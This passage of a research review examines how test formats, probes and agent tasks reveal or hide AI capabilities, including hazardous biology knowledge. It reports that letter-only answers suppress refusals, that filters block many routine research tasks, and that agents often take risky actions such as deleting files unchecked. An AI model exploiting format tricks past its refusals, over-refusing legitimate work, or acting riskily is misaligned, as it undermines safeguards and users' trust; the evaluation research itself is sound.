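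If a grader marked every refusal wrong, this could lower Llama's overall open-ended score by at most about 10 points and Qwen's by 1. But the refusals are concentrated on particular questions, so a model that nearly always refuses to discuss a topic could appear to know nothing about it.

To find out why refusals vanish, the researchers looked inside the models. A language model passes text through layers (Llama-3.1-8B has 32), each of which revises the numbers that determine the next token. A method called the "tuned lens" translates the numbers at any layer into a prediction of that token. The researchers measured refusal by the probability that Llama's reply would begin with "I", as in "I can't". This is a good marker because 99.5% of Llama's refusals began that way and only 1.7% of its other replies did.

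In the open-ended version, the probability of "I" rose gradually from about layer 11, and it rose further for questions that Llama usually refused. In the multiple-choice version, it stayed close to zero at every layer. Instead, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, whether or not the model refused the open-ended version.

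This timing suggests that settling on a letter prevents refusal, but the two could just happen together. To test this, Epifantsev and colleagues identified the attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) that contributed most to the four answer letters, and switched off the top ten in Llama. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off ten random heads in the same layers changed little.

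So choosing a letter seems to suppress refusal in Llama, but these ten heads account for only a small part of the effect. Llama would still rarely refuse with all of them switched off. In Qwen, the correct letter held up much better and refusal did not return, so the researchers claim a causal result only for Llama.

The instruction to reply with only a letter triggers the effect. The researchers took 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open-ended form but got right in multiple choice, and showed it the options without that instruction. The probability of "I" was about 0.5, and adding the instruction cut it to about 0.05. An evaluator who lists the options but lets the model explain its answer might therefore still get many refusals, and the score wouldn't be comparable with one from a letter-only test.

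The letter-only format has an advantage for measuring knowledge because it gets answers that an open-ended test would miss. But it is no use for checking whether a model's refusals would protect the public. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend running both formats side by side, which seems right as long as evaluators report refusals separately from wrong answers.

### Knowledge that neither format brings out

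Multiple-choice and open-ended tests both rely on a model's answers to questions, so both could miss knowledge that the model uses but can't report. A typist, for example, may type accurately without being able to say where each key is.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested models' grammar in 101 languages in two ways. Each test item is a pair of sentences that differ in one word's ending, such as "remain" and "remains". In the direct measurement, the evaluator feeds in each sentence separately, without a question, and counts the item as correct if the model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence as a whole. In the other test, the model sees both sentences and has to say which is grammatical by replying 1 or 2. Chen and Jumelet call the difference in accuracy the "inarticulate gap".

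For the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with 1 billion parameters, the gap was 0.473 in the seven languages with the most text online. The model clearly favored grammatical sentences, but its accuracy when asked to pick them out was at most 0.527, since accuracy can't exceed 1. Guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the gap was 0.070.

These figures are for base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. A base model may fail because it doesn't treat the prompt as a question, and Chen and Jumelet use the base models' gap as a baseline for that problem. In the versions trained to follow instructions, the gap fell from 0.228 in the smallest model to 0.038 in the largest.

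Bigger or newer models don't always have a small gap between their direct scores and their scores when asked. Among the largest models that Chen and Jumelet tested in each family, Llama 3 had an average gap of 0.219 across all languages. Gemma 4's gap was −0.062, meaning it did better when asked, partly because further training had lowered its direct score from 85.6% to 76.1%. The experiment covers only one kind of grammatical rule, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning, which might have helped the models answer.

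Reading probabilities directly raised most models' grammar scores, but the fill-in version of WMDP, which also reads probabilities, lowered their scores on that test. This is probably because the sentences in each grammar pair differ in a single ending, so little except grammar can make one more probable than the other, while four answers to a biology question differ in vocabulary, style and topic, which all affect how probable a model finds them. Reading probabilities directly is therefore most useful where an evaluator can write almost identical pairs, which is hard for most dangerous knowledge.

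Instead of a model's output, researchers can also examine its hidden states, which are the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. A "probe" is a simple classifier that learns to predict some fact about the prompt from those numbers. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a user's request needed outside information, whether it needed processing such as arithmetic, and whether it would change anything, as a booking does.

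On 920 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three labels right 94.0% of the time. When asked to classify the same requests, the model itself got all three right 68.0% of the time. Three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had similar or larger gaps. The labels are unrelated to danger, but researchers could in principle use the same method to look for dangerous knowledge that a model doesn't state.

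A successful probe is still weak evidence of an ability that anyone could use, partly because the probe itself learns from labelled examples. Choo and colleagues trained their probe on 1,600 labelled requests, whereas the model saw four examples in its prompt. The model may have misunderstood how the researchers wanted requests classified. It scored 98.0%, almost the same as the probe, on whether a request would change anything, and for that question the prompt included an explicit rule about verbs. Most of the gap came from the question of whether a request needed outside information.

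The wording of the requests was also often enough to predict the labels. A classifier that used only the words and short phrases in each request, without a language model, got all three labels right 83.3% of the time. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes' accuracy dropped to 60.5% and the word-based classifier's dropped to 38.6%, so the hidden states do seem to contain information beyond the wording. One of these requests mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look something up, but then gives the number in the text.

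A more basic problem is that a model may never use the information that a probe finds. To show that it does, researchers would have to alter the hidden states and see whether the model's choice of tools changed, much as Epifantsev and colleagues switched off attention heads and watched for refusals. Choo and colleagues list the lack of such a test among their limitations. Finding dangerous knowledge with a probe would be a good reason to try other prompts and further training, but it would not prove that an attacker could get at that knowledge.

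### Small models and stated answers

Most of the evidence about hazardous knowledge and hidden knowledge comes from small models, partly because outside researchers can't inspect the hidden states of the leading commercial models. The WMDP comparisons used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the probe experiment used models with up to 9 billion. Gringras tested large models in both formats but included no questions about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so none of these experiments tested a leading model on hazardous questions in both formats.

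Extrapolating from small models is risky because not all of these effects shrink as models get larger. The grammar gap nearly closed in the largest Gemma 3 model, and the advantage of multiple choice on news questions was smaller for stronger chatbots. But after correction for guessing, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models that Ran and colleagues tested, scored about 31 points higher on the full set of calculations with answer options than without. Refusals depend on how each company trains its models, so their effect on scores could grow or shrink as models improve.

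A larger experiment could settle most of this, but it would miss anything a model can do but can't state. Except in Ran and colleagues' calculations, the models in these tests only had to choose, judge or describe.

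## Writing code and using tools: agent tasks compared with question tests

An agent may fail a biology task because it doesn't know the biology or because it writes a program that doesn't run. To tell these causes apart, researchers can pose the same scientific problem once as a question and once as a job that needs working code. *Same Biology, Different Scores*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, does this with DISSECT, a test with nine biosecurity tasks. These include two matched pairs that cover molecular biology and reasoning about biosecurity.

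In a harmless pair of this kind, the question might be which of two yeast strains grew faster. In the version without code, the model would read a short table of measurements and name the strain. The version with code would involve the same biology, but the model would also have to read the raw data file, write and run a script to find the answer, and submit the result in the right form.

In DISSECT, models that scored close to the maximum without code could fall close to zero when they had to run code, and their ranking could change too. Since both versions need the same biological competence, the code version must have elicited less of it or made the models less willing to try. A company that had only the scores without code would greatly overestimate these models' abilities as agents. The usual criticism of question tests is the opposite, that they miss abilities.

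The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and it comes from only two pairs of tasks. A missing software package or a strict submission format in one programming environment could push every model's score towards zero. That seems quite possible here, because leading models routinely write working programs in other settings. Refusals may also account for some of the drop, since the researchers saw models refuse when a tool interface was present and comply when it was removed.

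### What tools add and what they cost

In DISSECT, code didn't always help the models, even when they could run it, and it could lower their scores on tasks that depended mostly on reasoning. Other experiments with tools also had mixed results.

The earlier 30-step example assumed that the model couldn't correct itself. Galanti (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse*, reports that models without tools became less accurate as a chain of unfamiliar reasoning steps grew longer. When they could correct themselves by writing, running and revising code, most of this decline disappeared, and even small models began to rival the leading ones. A question test without tools would therefore understate the abilities of small models most on such problems.

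Megagon Labs' *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs* reports that tools raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points but made the reasoning behind them worse. Models often accepted a tool's output instead of thinking the problem through. Poor reasoning is a serious problem for a scientist who has to trust the result, but it would matter less to an attacker who only needs a correct answer.

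Agents also depend on databases and software that other people built. Anthropic's *Paving the way for agents in biology* argues that much of this infrastructure suits human users and is hard for agents to navigate. An agent may therefore score badly because a database is hard for it to use, then do much better once somebody builds a better interface, even if the model hasn't changed.

A single score can hide which part of the work went wrong. In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, the blogger acribbs distinguishes four skills: following a plan that names the tools, choosing the tools, recovering from a corrupted file, and judging whether the results make sense. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) tests some of these by giving agents ten data-analysis tasks, first with ordinary files and then with altered ones. Agents could build whole analysis pipelines but failed when the files were corrupt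 or contained decoys.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) similarly found that agents were better at choosing specialised biological software than at operating it. Six of seven agents scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions about which of 53 programs performs a given function, but most couldn't operate two such programs correctly every time.

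### Designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot

SecureBio's robot-programming task, described earlier, is part of *ABC-Bench*, a larger test of agents. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a programming environment and three tasks: designing DNA fragments, writing a script for the robot, and a dual-use design task that three of the models refused every time.

In the first task, the agent divides a DNA sequence into shorter pieces that a supplier can make and that will join correctly in the laboratory. In the second, it writes a program that makes a robot measure and mix the liquids needed to join such pieces. Both are common procedures in biology, and instructions for them are widely available.

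A program marks the results by checking, for example, whether the fragments fit together into the original sequence, or whether the robot script uses the right volumes and equipment. An agent earns partial credit for each requirement it meets. If there were four requirements, an agent that always missed the same one would score 0.75 but might never produce a usable result, so the score isn't the share of attempts that worked.

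Each model attempted each task ten times at its highest reasoning setting. The table gives the average scores on the two laboratory tasks. Liu and colleagues excluded refused attempts from these averages, so the table also shows how often each model refused the fragment task.

| Model | Fragment design | Fragment attempts refused | Robot script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0% | 0.51 |
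| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 | 52% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 58% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 28% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0% | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 1% | 0.73 |
| Human experts | 0.33 | – | 0.20 |

The experts had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of hands-on molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. They could spend up to five hours on a task and couldn't use AI. Twelve people did the fragment task and nine did the robot task. The experts spent 175 hours in total across all three tasks. Every model beat the expert average on both tasks in the table.

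This comparison probably exaggerates the models' lead in biology. Some experts lost points through programming errors, though Liu and colleagues corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation before marking. Biologists who need DNA fragments normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand rather than write a script. SecureBio also notes that the models outpaced the experts most consistently in coding.

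The experts' instructions also differed slightly from the models' and contained more biological hints, which should have helped the experts. But Liu and colleagues later changed the robot task and improved the models' prompts, while the experts had no similar chance to improve after feedback. The scores are good evidence that these agents can do the work, but weaker evidence of how far they surpass a biologist who uses familiar tools.

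In June 2025, Liu and colleagues tested whether the robot scripts would work outside a simulator, in a real laboratory. They used o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model that was then among the leading models. A human assistant gave it a commercial kit's instructions, photographs of the robot's work surface, and the locations and concentrations of the materials. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the script. If the script produced an error, the assistant passed the error message back without further advice, and the model consistently fixed that error on its next attempt.

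Sequencing confirmed that all three runs joined the DNA correctly, a higher success rate than the model had achieved in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model didn't always check its work thoroughly when it used the simulator alone, whereas the assistant kept running the script until the errors were gone. If so, the simulated test understated what the model could do with a little routine help from a person.

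Three runs are too few to show how reliable the model is, though. A model with only a 50% chance of success on each run would still succeed in all three one time in eight. The experiment also used the kit's own test DNA, which should be an easy case, and a different robot from the one in the simulation. The assistant did the remaining bench work.

ABC-Bench has no matching set of questions about the same fragments and scripts, so its scores can't show how much a question test would have missed. A company might have expected these results from the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 had already beaten most of the experts. The laboratory runs do show that a model's instructions can work when a machine carries them out, which a quiz can't. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete most of their tasks by writing code, and the step from knowledge to action is probably easiest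 in code.

### Refusals that appear when a model has tools

The fragment scores depend heavily on how refusals are counted. Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on the 42% of attempts it didn't refuse. If refusals counted as zero, it would score about 0.42 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 0.35, barely above the human average. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that never refused, would keep its 0.96 and look more than twice as capable as either.

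The same models almost never refused the robot task, so their refusals depended on the task. DISSECT suggests that the interface matters too, because the models it tested sometimes refused a task when they had tools but attempted it when they had none. In the multiple-choice experiments with Llama, requiring a single-letter answer nearly eliminated refusals. Moving from a letter-only quiz to an agent task could therefore make a model more likely to refuse while also raising the skill required.

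Many refusals come from filters that the model's provider runs separately, which block a request before the model can respond. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and scaffold on 61 routine research tasks adapted from published biology. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of attempts, and in most combinations these filters were the main cause. For GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of attempts, while the model itself declined 4%.

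These filters seem to react mainly to wording. Wintermute and colleagues also wrote 46 fictional tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. Systems that refused more of the routine tasks tended to refuse more of the hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), and nearly all systems refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Such refusals are weak evidence of whether the model could have done the work.

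Filters disrupt agents more than question tests because one refusal at any step can end a whole task. Suppose a filter has a 3% chance of blocking each message. A test with one message per question would lose 3% of its answers, but an agent that needs 20 messages would get through them all only 54% of the time. This could explain why the models in DISSECT refused more often with tools, although Wintermute and colleagues didn't test this explanation by giving models the same task with and without tools.

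In a related test, *BioSecBench-Function*, the top-ranked system depended on whether refusals counted as failures. The test has 111 tasks in which agents work out biological functions from published data. According to LatchBio's *we can detect new pathogens in days*, Claude Opus 5 led with 50.3% when refusals were excluded. Counting them as failures cut its score to 42.3% and put Grok 4.6 ahead with 44.1%. The two Opus 5 scores imply that it refused about 16% of the time.

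The lower score is a fair estimate of what an ordinary user gets from Opus 5. The higher score is closer to what someone who bypassed the refusals would get, so it is the better measure of danger, as long as the questions a model refuses aren't unusually hard or easy.

### Recognising a risk and acting on it

Question tests can also misrepresent how safely an agent will behave. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared what nine models said about risky actions with what they did. They built three tests from each of 328 records of agents doing everyday jobs, such as managing files or payments, using tools simulated by another language model.

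In the knowledge test, the model reads a short summary of an agent's action and answers whether it was risky. In one summary, a user wants to free up space on a nearly full disk, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they are important. In the identification test, the model judges the full record, including the user's instructions and each use of a tool. In the action test, the record stops before the risky step, and the model takes over as the agent. A language model rates the safety of what the tested model does next from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

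The table shows the pass rates for five of the models. The last column gives the rates for the action test with safety guidelines added to the prompt.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Action | Action with safety guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% |
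| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% |

All nine models passed more than 98% of the knowledge questions, and none passed more than 26% of the action tests. The gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it was no smaller in more capable models. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did no better than the others until it received the guidelines.

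The design makes the contrast look larger than it would be in everyday use. Every record contains a risky action, so the right answer in the first two tests is always "yes", and a model that called everything risky would score 100%. The action test uses only situations in which an agent had already taken a risky action. Tang and colleagues started with 934 records, and their automatic check found a risky action in 524 of them. A model with a pass rate of 18% on the hardest situations could behave much more safely across all 934.

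A large gap would probably still remain after allowing for this. The guidelines roughly tripled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate, so the model was able to act more safely but often didn't do so unprompted. In another experiment, a second copy of the model reviewed each proposed action and sent risky ones back for revision, which raised the pass rate to 79.6%. The models evidently had useful knowledge about risk that they didn't ordinarily apply when acting as agents.

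These results fit well with Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument that a model's answers are a poor guide to an agent's tendencies. The results matter less for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker would tell an agent what to do and wouldn't depend on it to remember a relevant fact without prompting. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025, and developers may since have done more to train models to behave safely as agents.

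### Predicting agent scores from cheaper tests

Question tests might still predict an agent's ability even if they don't measure it directly. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea by trying to predict agent scores from a small selection of items that are cheaper to run.

The study used 14 models, 19 ordinary benchmarks and four agent benchmarks. The ordinary benchmarks contain nearly 60,000 items, including science questions, logic problems, visual puzzles and short programming exercises. One agent benchmark, GAIA, requires research on the web. The other three require an agent to repair software or write tests that expose a bug.

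PACE first rates each item by the Spearman rank correlation (ρ) between the models' results on it and their scores on the agent benchmark. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Suppose four models score 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on the agent benchmark. An item that only the best two get right helps predict these scores, but one that all four get right does not. PACE uses the absolute value of ρ, so an item that only the worst two get right is as useful as one that only the best two get right.

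PACE also looks for items that capture broad differences between models. It uses singular value decomposition, a method that summarises a large table of scores with a few underlying dimensions. If *V*<sub>c,i</sub> is the weight of item *i* on dimension *c*, the item's importance is

*h*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>c</sub> *V*<sub>c,i</sub>².

PACE selects some items for their high |ρ<sub>i</sub>| alone and others for a high value of *h*<sub>i</sub> × |ρ<sub>i</sub>|, up to a total of 100 in the main experiment. For each group, it fits a formula that converts a model's results into a predicted agent score. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two:

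*ŷ* = λ*ŷ*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − λ)*ŷ*<sub>G</sub>,

where L is the group selected for relevance alone, G is the other group, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

To check the predictions, Song and colleagues left out one model, selected the items and fitted the formulas using the other 13, then predicted the missing model's score. They repeated this for each of the 14 models. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs in which PACE correctly picked the better agent. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

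| Agent benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 78.5% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85.4% |
| SWT-bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90.1% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84.4% |

This is impressive for 100 short items. Running all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $600, and PACE costs less than 1% as much as a full agent evaluation. A developer could use PACE to check many versions of a model during training and run the full test only on the promising ones.

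A small average error doesn't always mean that PACE ranks models well. SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error in the table but also the worst rank correlation. The models' scores on it are probably close together, so even a rough prediction has a small error, but a small error is enough to reverse the order of two models. The errors are also too large to show which side of a threshold a model is on when its predicted score is close to it. If a company set a danger threshold of 50% on a test like GAIA and PACE predicted 46%, the true score could easily be above 50%.

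The items PACE selects can have little to do with the task. SWE-bench Verified requires an agent to repair code from a written description, yet 63 of the 100 items used to predict its scores come from two visual benchmarks, one of puzzles and one about web pages. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already do the basic coding items, so the visual items distinguished between them better. That may be true of these 14 models, but a developer could train a new model to write excellent code without improving its ability to interpret images, and PACE would then predict too low a score for it.

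With nearly 60,000 items and only 13 models, some items will also match the agent ranking by luck. Song and colleagues guard against this by rating each item separately instead of fitting all of them at once. A standard method that fits all items together reproduced the known SWT-bench scores almost perfectly, but its predictions for unseen models were off by 7.77 points on average. PACE's error rose only from 4.14 points on known models to 5.12 on unseen ones.

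Leaving out one model may still be too easy a check. The 14 include several close relatives, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, or Kimi K2 and K2.5, so PACE's predictions often drew on data from a very similar model. Song and colleagues recommend updating the reference group regularly, and warn that errors may grow for a model with a different design or training method. Companies that test for dangerous capabilities are most interested in such a model, because it may be able to do something its predecessors couldn't.

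None of the four agent benchmarks covers biology or hacking, and the little evidence from biology is less encouraging. In ABC-Bench, the models' rankings on fragment design and on the robot script have a correlation of about −0.35. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, came second on one task and last on the other. With eight models and so many refusals, the result is compatible with no relationship, but it doesn't support the idea of a general "biology ability" that a simpler test could track.

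A developer could try to build a version of PACE for dangerous tasks, but would first need agent scores from a dozen or more models on each task. Some of the most capable models, whose scores would matter most for the formula, would refuse the tasks.

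## Images, molecules and biological sequences: abilities that words describe badly

An agent that writes a program still works in text, but people solve many problems, such as fitting a jigsaw piece, without putting them into words. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents BabyVision, a set of 388 questions about pictures that tests models on such problems. A model might have to find the odd one out in a grid of similar shapes, follow one line through a tangle, count stacked blocks or continue a pattern. The questions need no specialist knowledge and very little reading.

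The models answered in words, choosing an option in about a third of the questions and writing a short answer in the rest. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest among the models with 49.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was second with 34.4%, while sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. On a subset of 20 questions, Gemini scored about 20 points lower than six-year-olds, though all the children came from a single school population.

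Harder image tests had barely revealed this weakness. Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, but a good score there partly reflects knowledge and clues in the text. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model could reach 42.9% without seeing the pictures.

### The verbalization bottleneck

Chen and colleagues blame the low scores on a "verbalization bottleneck". They argue that current models translate a picture into a language-like form before reasoning about it, and so lose whatever language can't express.

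Suppose a maze has three entrances, A, B and C, and only one leads to the centre. A person runs a finger along the paths and says "B". A model that reasons in words has to write something like "from B go right, take the second opening, then follow the long wall down", and if it miscounts the openings it ends up on a different path. The answer is a single letter, but the route is very hard to describe. In a similar BabyVision puzzle, winding lines connect three pieces of rubbish to three coloured bins. Gemini described the lines at length, switched from one to another at a crossing, and mixed up two of the bins.

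The test would understate a model's ability if the model traced the route correctly but couldn't report it. Chen and colleagues believe instead that the model loses the route while reasoning, which would mean it can't solve the maze by that method. The adults also had to answer in words and got nearly all the answers right, so the form of the answer can't be much of an obstacle in itself.

### Answering by drawing

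Chen and colleagues also adapted 280 items into a companion test for image generators, called BabyVision-Gen. The generator marks its solution on the picture, for example by circling the odd shape or drawing the route. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compares the result with a human-drawn solution.

This automatic judge agreed with human markers on 96.1% of the drawings by Google's Nano Banana Pro. Agreement was high partly because most of the drawings were wrong. A judge that rejected every one would have agreed with the markers 73% of the time. The judge accepted 67 of the 75 drawings that the markers accepted, which is still good enough for a rough score.

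The table compares the three generators with the best model that answered in words.

| Kind of task | Gemini 3 Pro Preview (words) | Nano Banana Pro (drawing) | GPT-Image-1.5 (drawing) | Qwen-Image-Edit (drawing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling similar shapes apart | 46.2% | 24.5% | 9.6% | 4.7% |
| Following lines and paths | 43.4% | 6.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Judging space and depth | 53.7% | 13.0% | 12.4% | 7.3% |
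| Completing patterns | 53.9% | 22.8% | 16.7% | 7.9% |
| All tasks | 49.7% | 18.3% | 9.8% | 4.8% |

Chen and colleagues' results don't support their introduction's claim that drawing brings promising gains, especially in following lines and paths. The generators did worst in that category. None of them drew a correct route in three attempts at each of 18 mazes, while Gemini solved 30% of its mazes in words.

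Drawing worked better when the solution was a simple mark. Nano Banana Pro circled the odd one out in 35.4% of cases, beating every model that answered in words except Gemini (56.3%). An image generator beat all the models that answered in words on only one task, counting stacked blocks. That result comes from five pictures, and the generator answered by writing a number on them.

The generators and the question-answering models are different systems, so we can't conclude that drawing is a worse way to bring out a model's visual ability. Nano Banana Pro's failures are weak evidence of what Gemini 3 Pro might show if it could draw. Chen and colleagues warn that the two tests aren't directly comparable.

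The marking also differed, because a drawn route had to match the reference exactly, whereas a model answering in words could guess correctly. A small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved 28.3% of the mazes in words, almost as many as Gemini, though it scored only 14.6% on the whole test. Both models' maze scores probably include a lot of guessing.

In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by testing the same model with and without a drawing. The model wrote a short hint describing a drawing that would help, an image generator produced it, and the model answered using both the original image and the drawing. Adding the drawing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points across 13 pairings of model and generator. Two systems that can both answer and draw, BAGEL and Janus-Pro-7B, each did worse with the drawing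 on eight of the ten tasks.

Drawing helped consistently on only one task, judging whether an object would fit in a certain place. It raised accuracy on that task in 12 of the 13 pairings, by up to 23.8 points. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the drawing showed exactly the imagined scene that the question was about.

On most other tasks the model requested the wrong picture. Of the failures that Yu and colleagues examined, 66% began with a bad hint and 28% with a faulty drawing. The hint is text, so the experiment still depended partly on language. But even a correct helper picture raised one model's accuracy on mazes only from 44.7% to 49.8%, so these models don't seem to have much hidden skill that the right drawing would reveal.

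### Newer scores, still in words

The gap between people and models also appears outside BabyVision. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) reports a large gap on 1,505 questions about everyday scenes, and finds that giving models more opportunity to reason helps only a little.

Resizing the picture helps much more. In *ResVision*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models on BabyVision in November 2026. They first showed each model the original pictures, then resized each picture according to how much fine detail it had, and finally let the model zoom in on parts of the resized picture as well.

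| Model | Original picture | Resized | Resized, with zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 55.1% | 74.1% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47.2% | 70.9% | 77.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.5% | 60.1% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5% | 48.5% | 59.4% |

Resizing alone raised each model's score by 15 to 24 points. It adds no information to a picture, and the models answered in words both before and after, so language can't explain the difference. The more likely obstacle is the step before reasoning, in which a model cuts the picture into patches and converts each into a "visual token", a list of numbers. Details smaller than a patch blur together, and enlarging the picture spreads them over more tokens.

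A second experiment in *ResVision* shows that a model can also fail to use information that survives this step. The researchers showed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next strips of 6 to 20 objects. A simple classifier, trained to read the number of objects from the visual tokens, got every test strip right. The model counted almost perfectly when the objects were sparse, but got 26.7% right when there was one object per token and none when they were packed more tightly.

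The verbalization bottleneck doesn't explain this failure very well, because "fifteen" is easy to put into words. But as with the probes for tool use, the classifier's success doesn't show that a user could get the right count from the model.

BabyVision's original scores therefore understated what models could do when answering in words, mainly because of how the pictures were given to them. The best new score is still 13 points below the adult average.

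### Can video models reason?

A video generator can show a dot moving through a maze step by step, whereas an image generator has to produce the finished route all at once. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this amounts to an early form of visual reasoning. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's video generator, Veo 3, on tasks it had not been specially trained for. They gave it a starting picture and a written instruction, and generated 18,384 videos. They judged twelve videos by eye for each of 62 tasks, and measured success more systematically for seven others.

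Veo 3 found a legal route through 78% of five-by-five grid mazes within ten tries, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. Allowing ten tries raises the score considerably, because a model with only a 14% chance of success on each try would also solve 78% of mazes within ten. Veo 3 did worse than chance on some visual analogies that required rotating or reflecting a shape.

A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion using MME-CoF, a test with 59 tasks in 12 categories, including geometry, physics and medical images. They generated six videos per task with each of six models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the videos from 0 to 4. OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average score, 1.72, and the standard version of Veo 3 averaged 1.45. Veo 3 could follow short paths with few branches but failed on longer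 ones. Guo and colleagues concluded that video models were not yet reliable reasoners on their own.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Wiedemer and colleagues often report the best of ten tries, while Guo and colleagues average all six. The marks in MME-CoF also combine five criteria, such as how smooth the video is and how well it follows the instructions, rather than counting the tasks a model solved. Kling, a Chinese video model, had the highest mark for visual stability (2.43) but 0.01 for following instructions, so a model can evidently earn marks for a steady video of the wrong thing. But even the best model scored only 0.59 for following instructions, which supports the sceptics.

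Wiedemer and colleagues regard their scores as a lower bound on Veo 3's competence, citing Firestone's distinction between competence and performance. They have good reason to, because on one task, completing a symmetrical pattern, the best wording of the instruction beat the worst by 64 percentage points. However, some of the competence may not be visual, because the system includes a language model that rewrites the user's instruction. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles itself, but they found that a language model alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro, couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture.

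When given the mazes as text characters, Gemini beat Veo 3 on the small ones but did worse on nine-by-nine grids. So a test in only one format could understate either model's abilities.

Veo 3 alone may not solve even small mazes reliably enough to meet Harding and Sharadin's definition of an ability. It comes closer when combined with a program that checks each route and tries again, which is how someone who wanted a result would naturally use it. This approach depends on recognising a correct result, which is easy with a maze but often hard in biology.

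All of these image and video studies used harmless tasks, so they tell us about dangerous abilities only by analogy. The closest link to dangerous abilities is probably the Virology Capabilities Test, since most of its questions include an image. A model that misreads a laboratory photograph because of the photograph's size would lose marks on that test for reasons unrelated to virology. Evaluators could check for this by resizing the images.

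### Models that cannot answer questions

Many models used in biology and chemistry can't take a question-answering test. Molecule generators output chemical structures, protein models output amino acid sequences, and genome models output DNA sequences. People usually prompt them with part of a sequence or a list of desired properties rather than a question in English.

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, gave an early warning about such models. They showed that software for designing medicines could also propose thousands of highly toxic molecules within hours, including a known nerve agent. They didn't make any of the molecules, so the toxicity ratings of the new ones were only another program's predictions. Nobody knows how many would have been as poisonous as predicted, or possible to make.

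One way to assess a sequence model is to measure how well it predicts real sequences that it hasn't seen. The usual measure is perplexity. If the model gives probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to the correct letter at position *i* of a sequence with *N* letters, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>).

DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses blindly gives each a probability of 1/4 and has a perplexity of 4. A model that always gives the correct letter a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Perplexity, like Chen and Jumelet's direct measurement of grammar, is calculated from the model's probabilities without asking it questions, so refusals and misunderstood instructions can't affect the result. But a low perplexity shows only that the model has learned patterns in real sequences, and a new sequence that fits those patterns may still do nothing useful in a cell.

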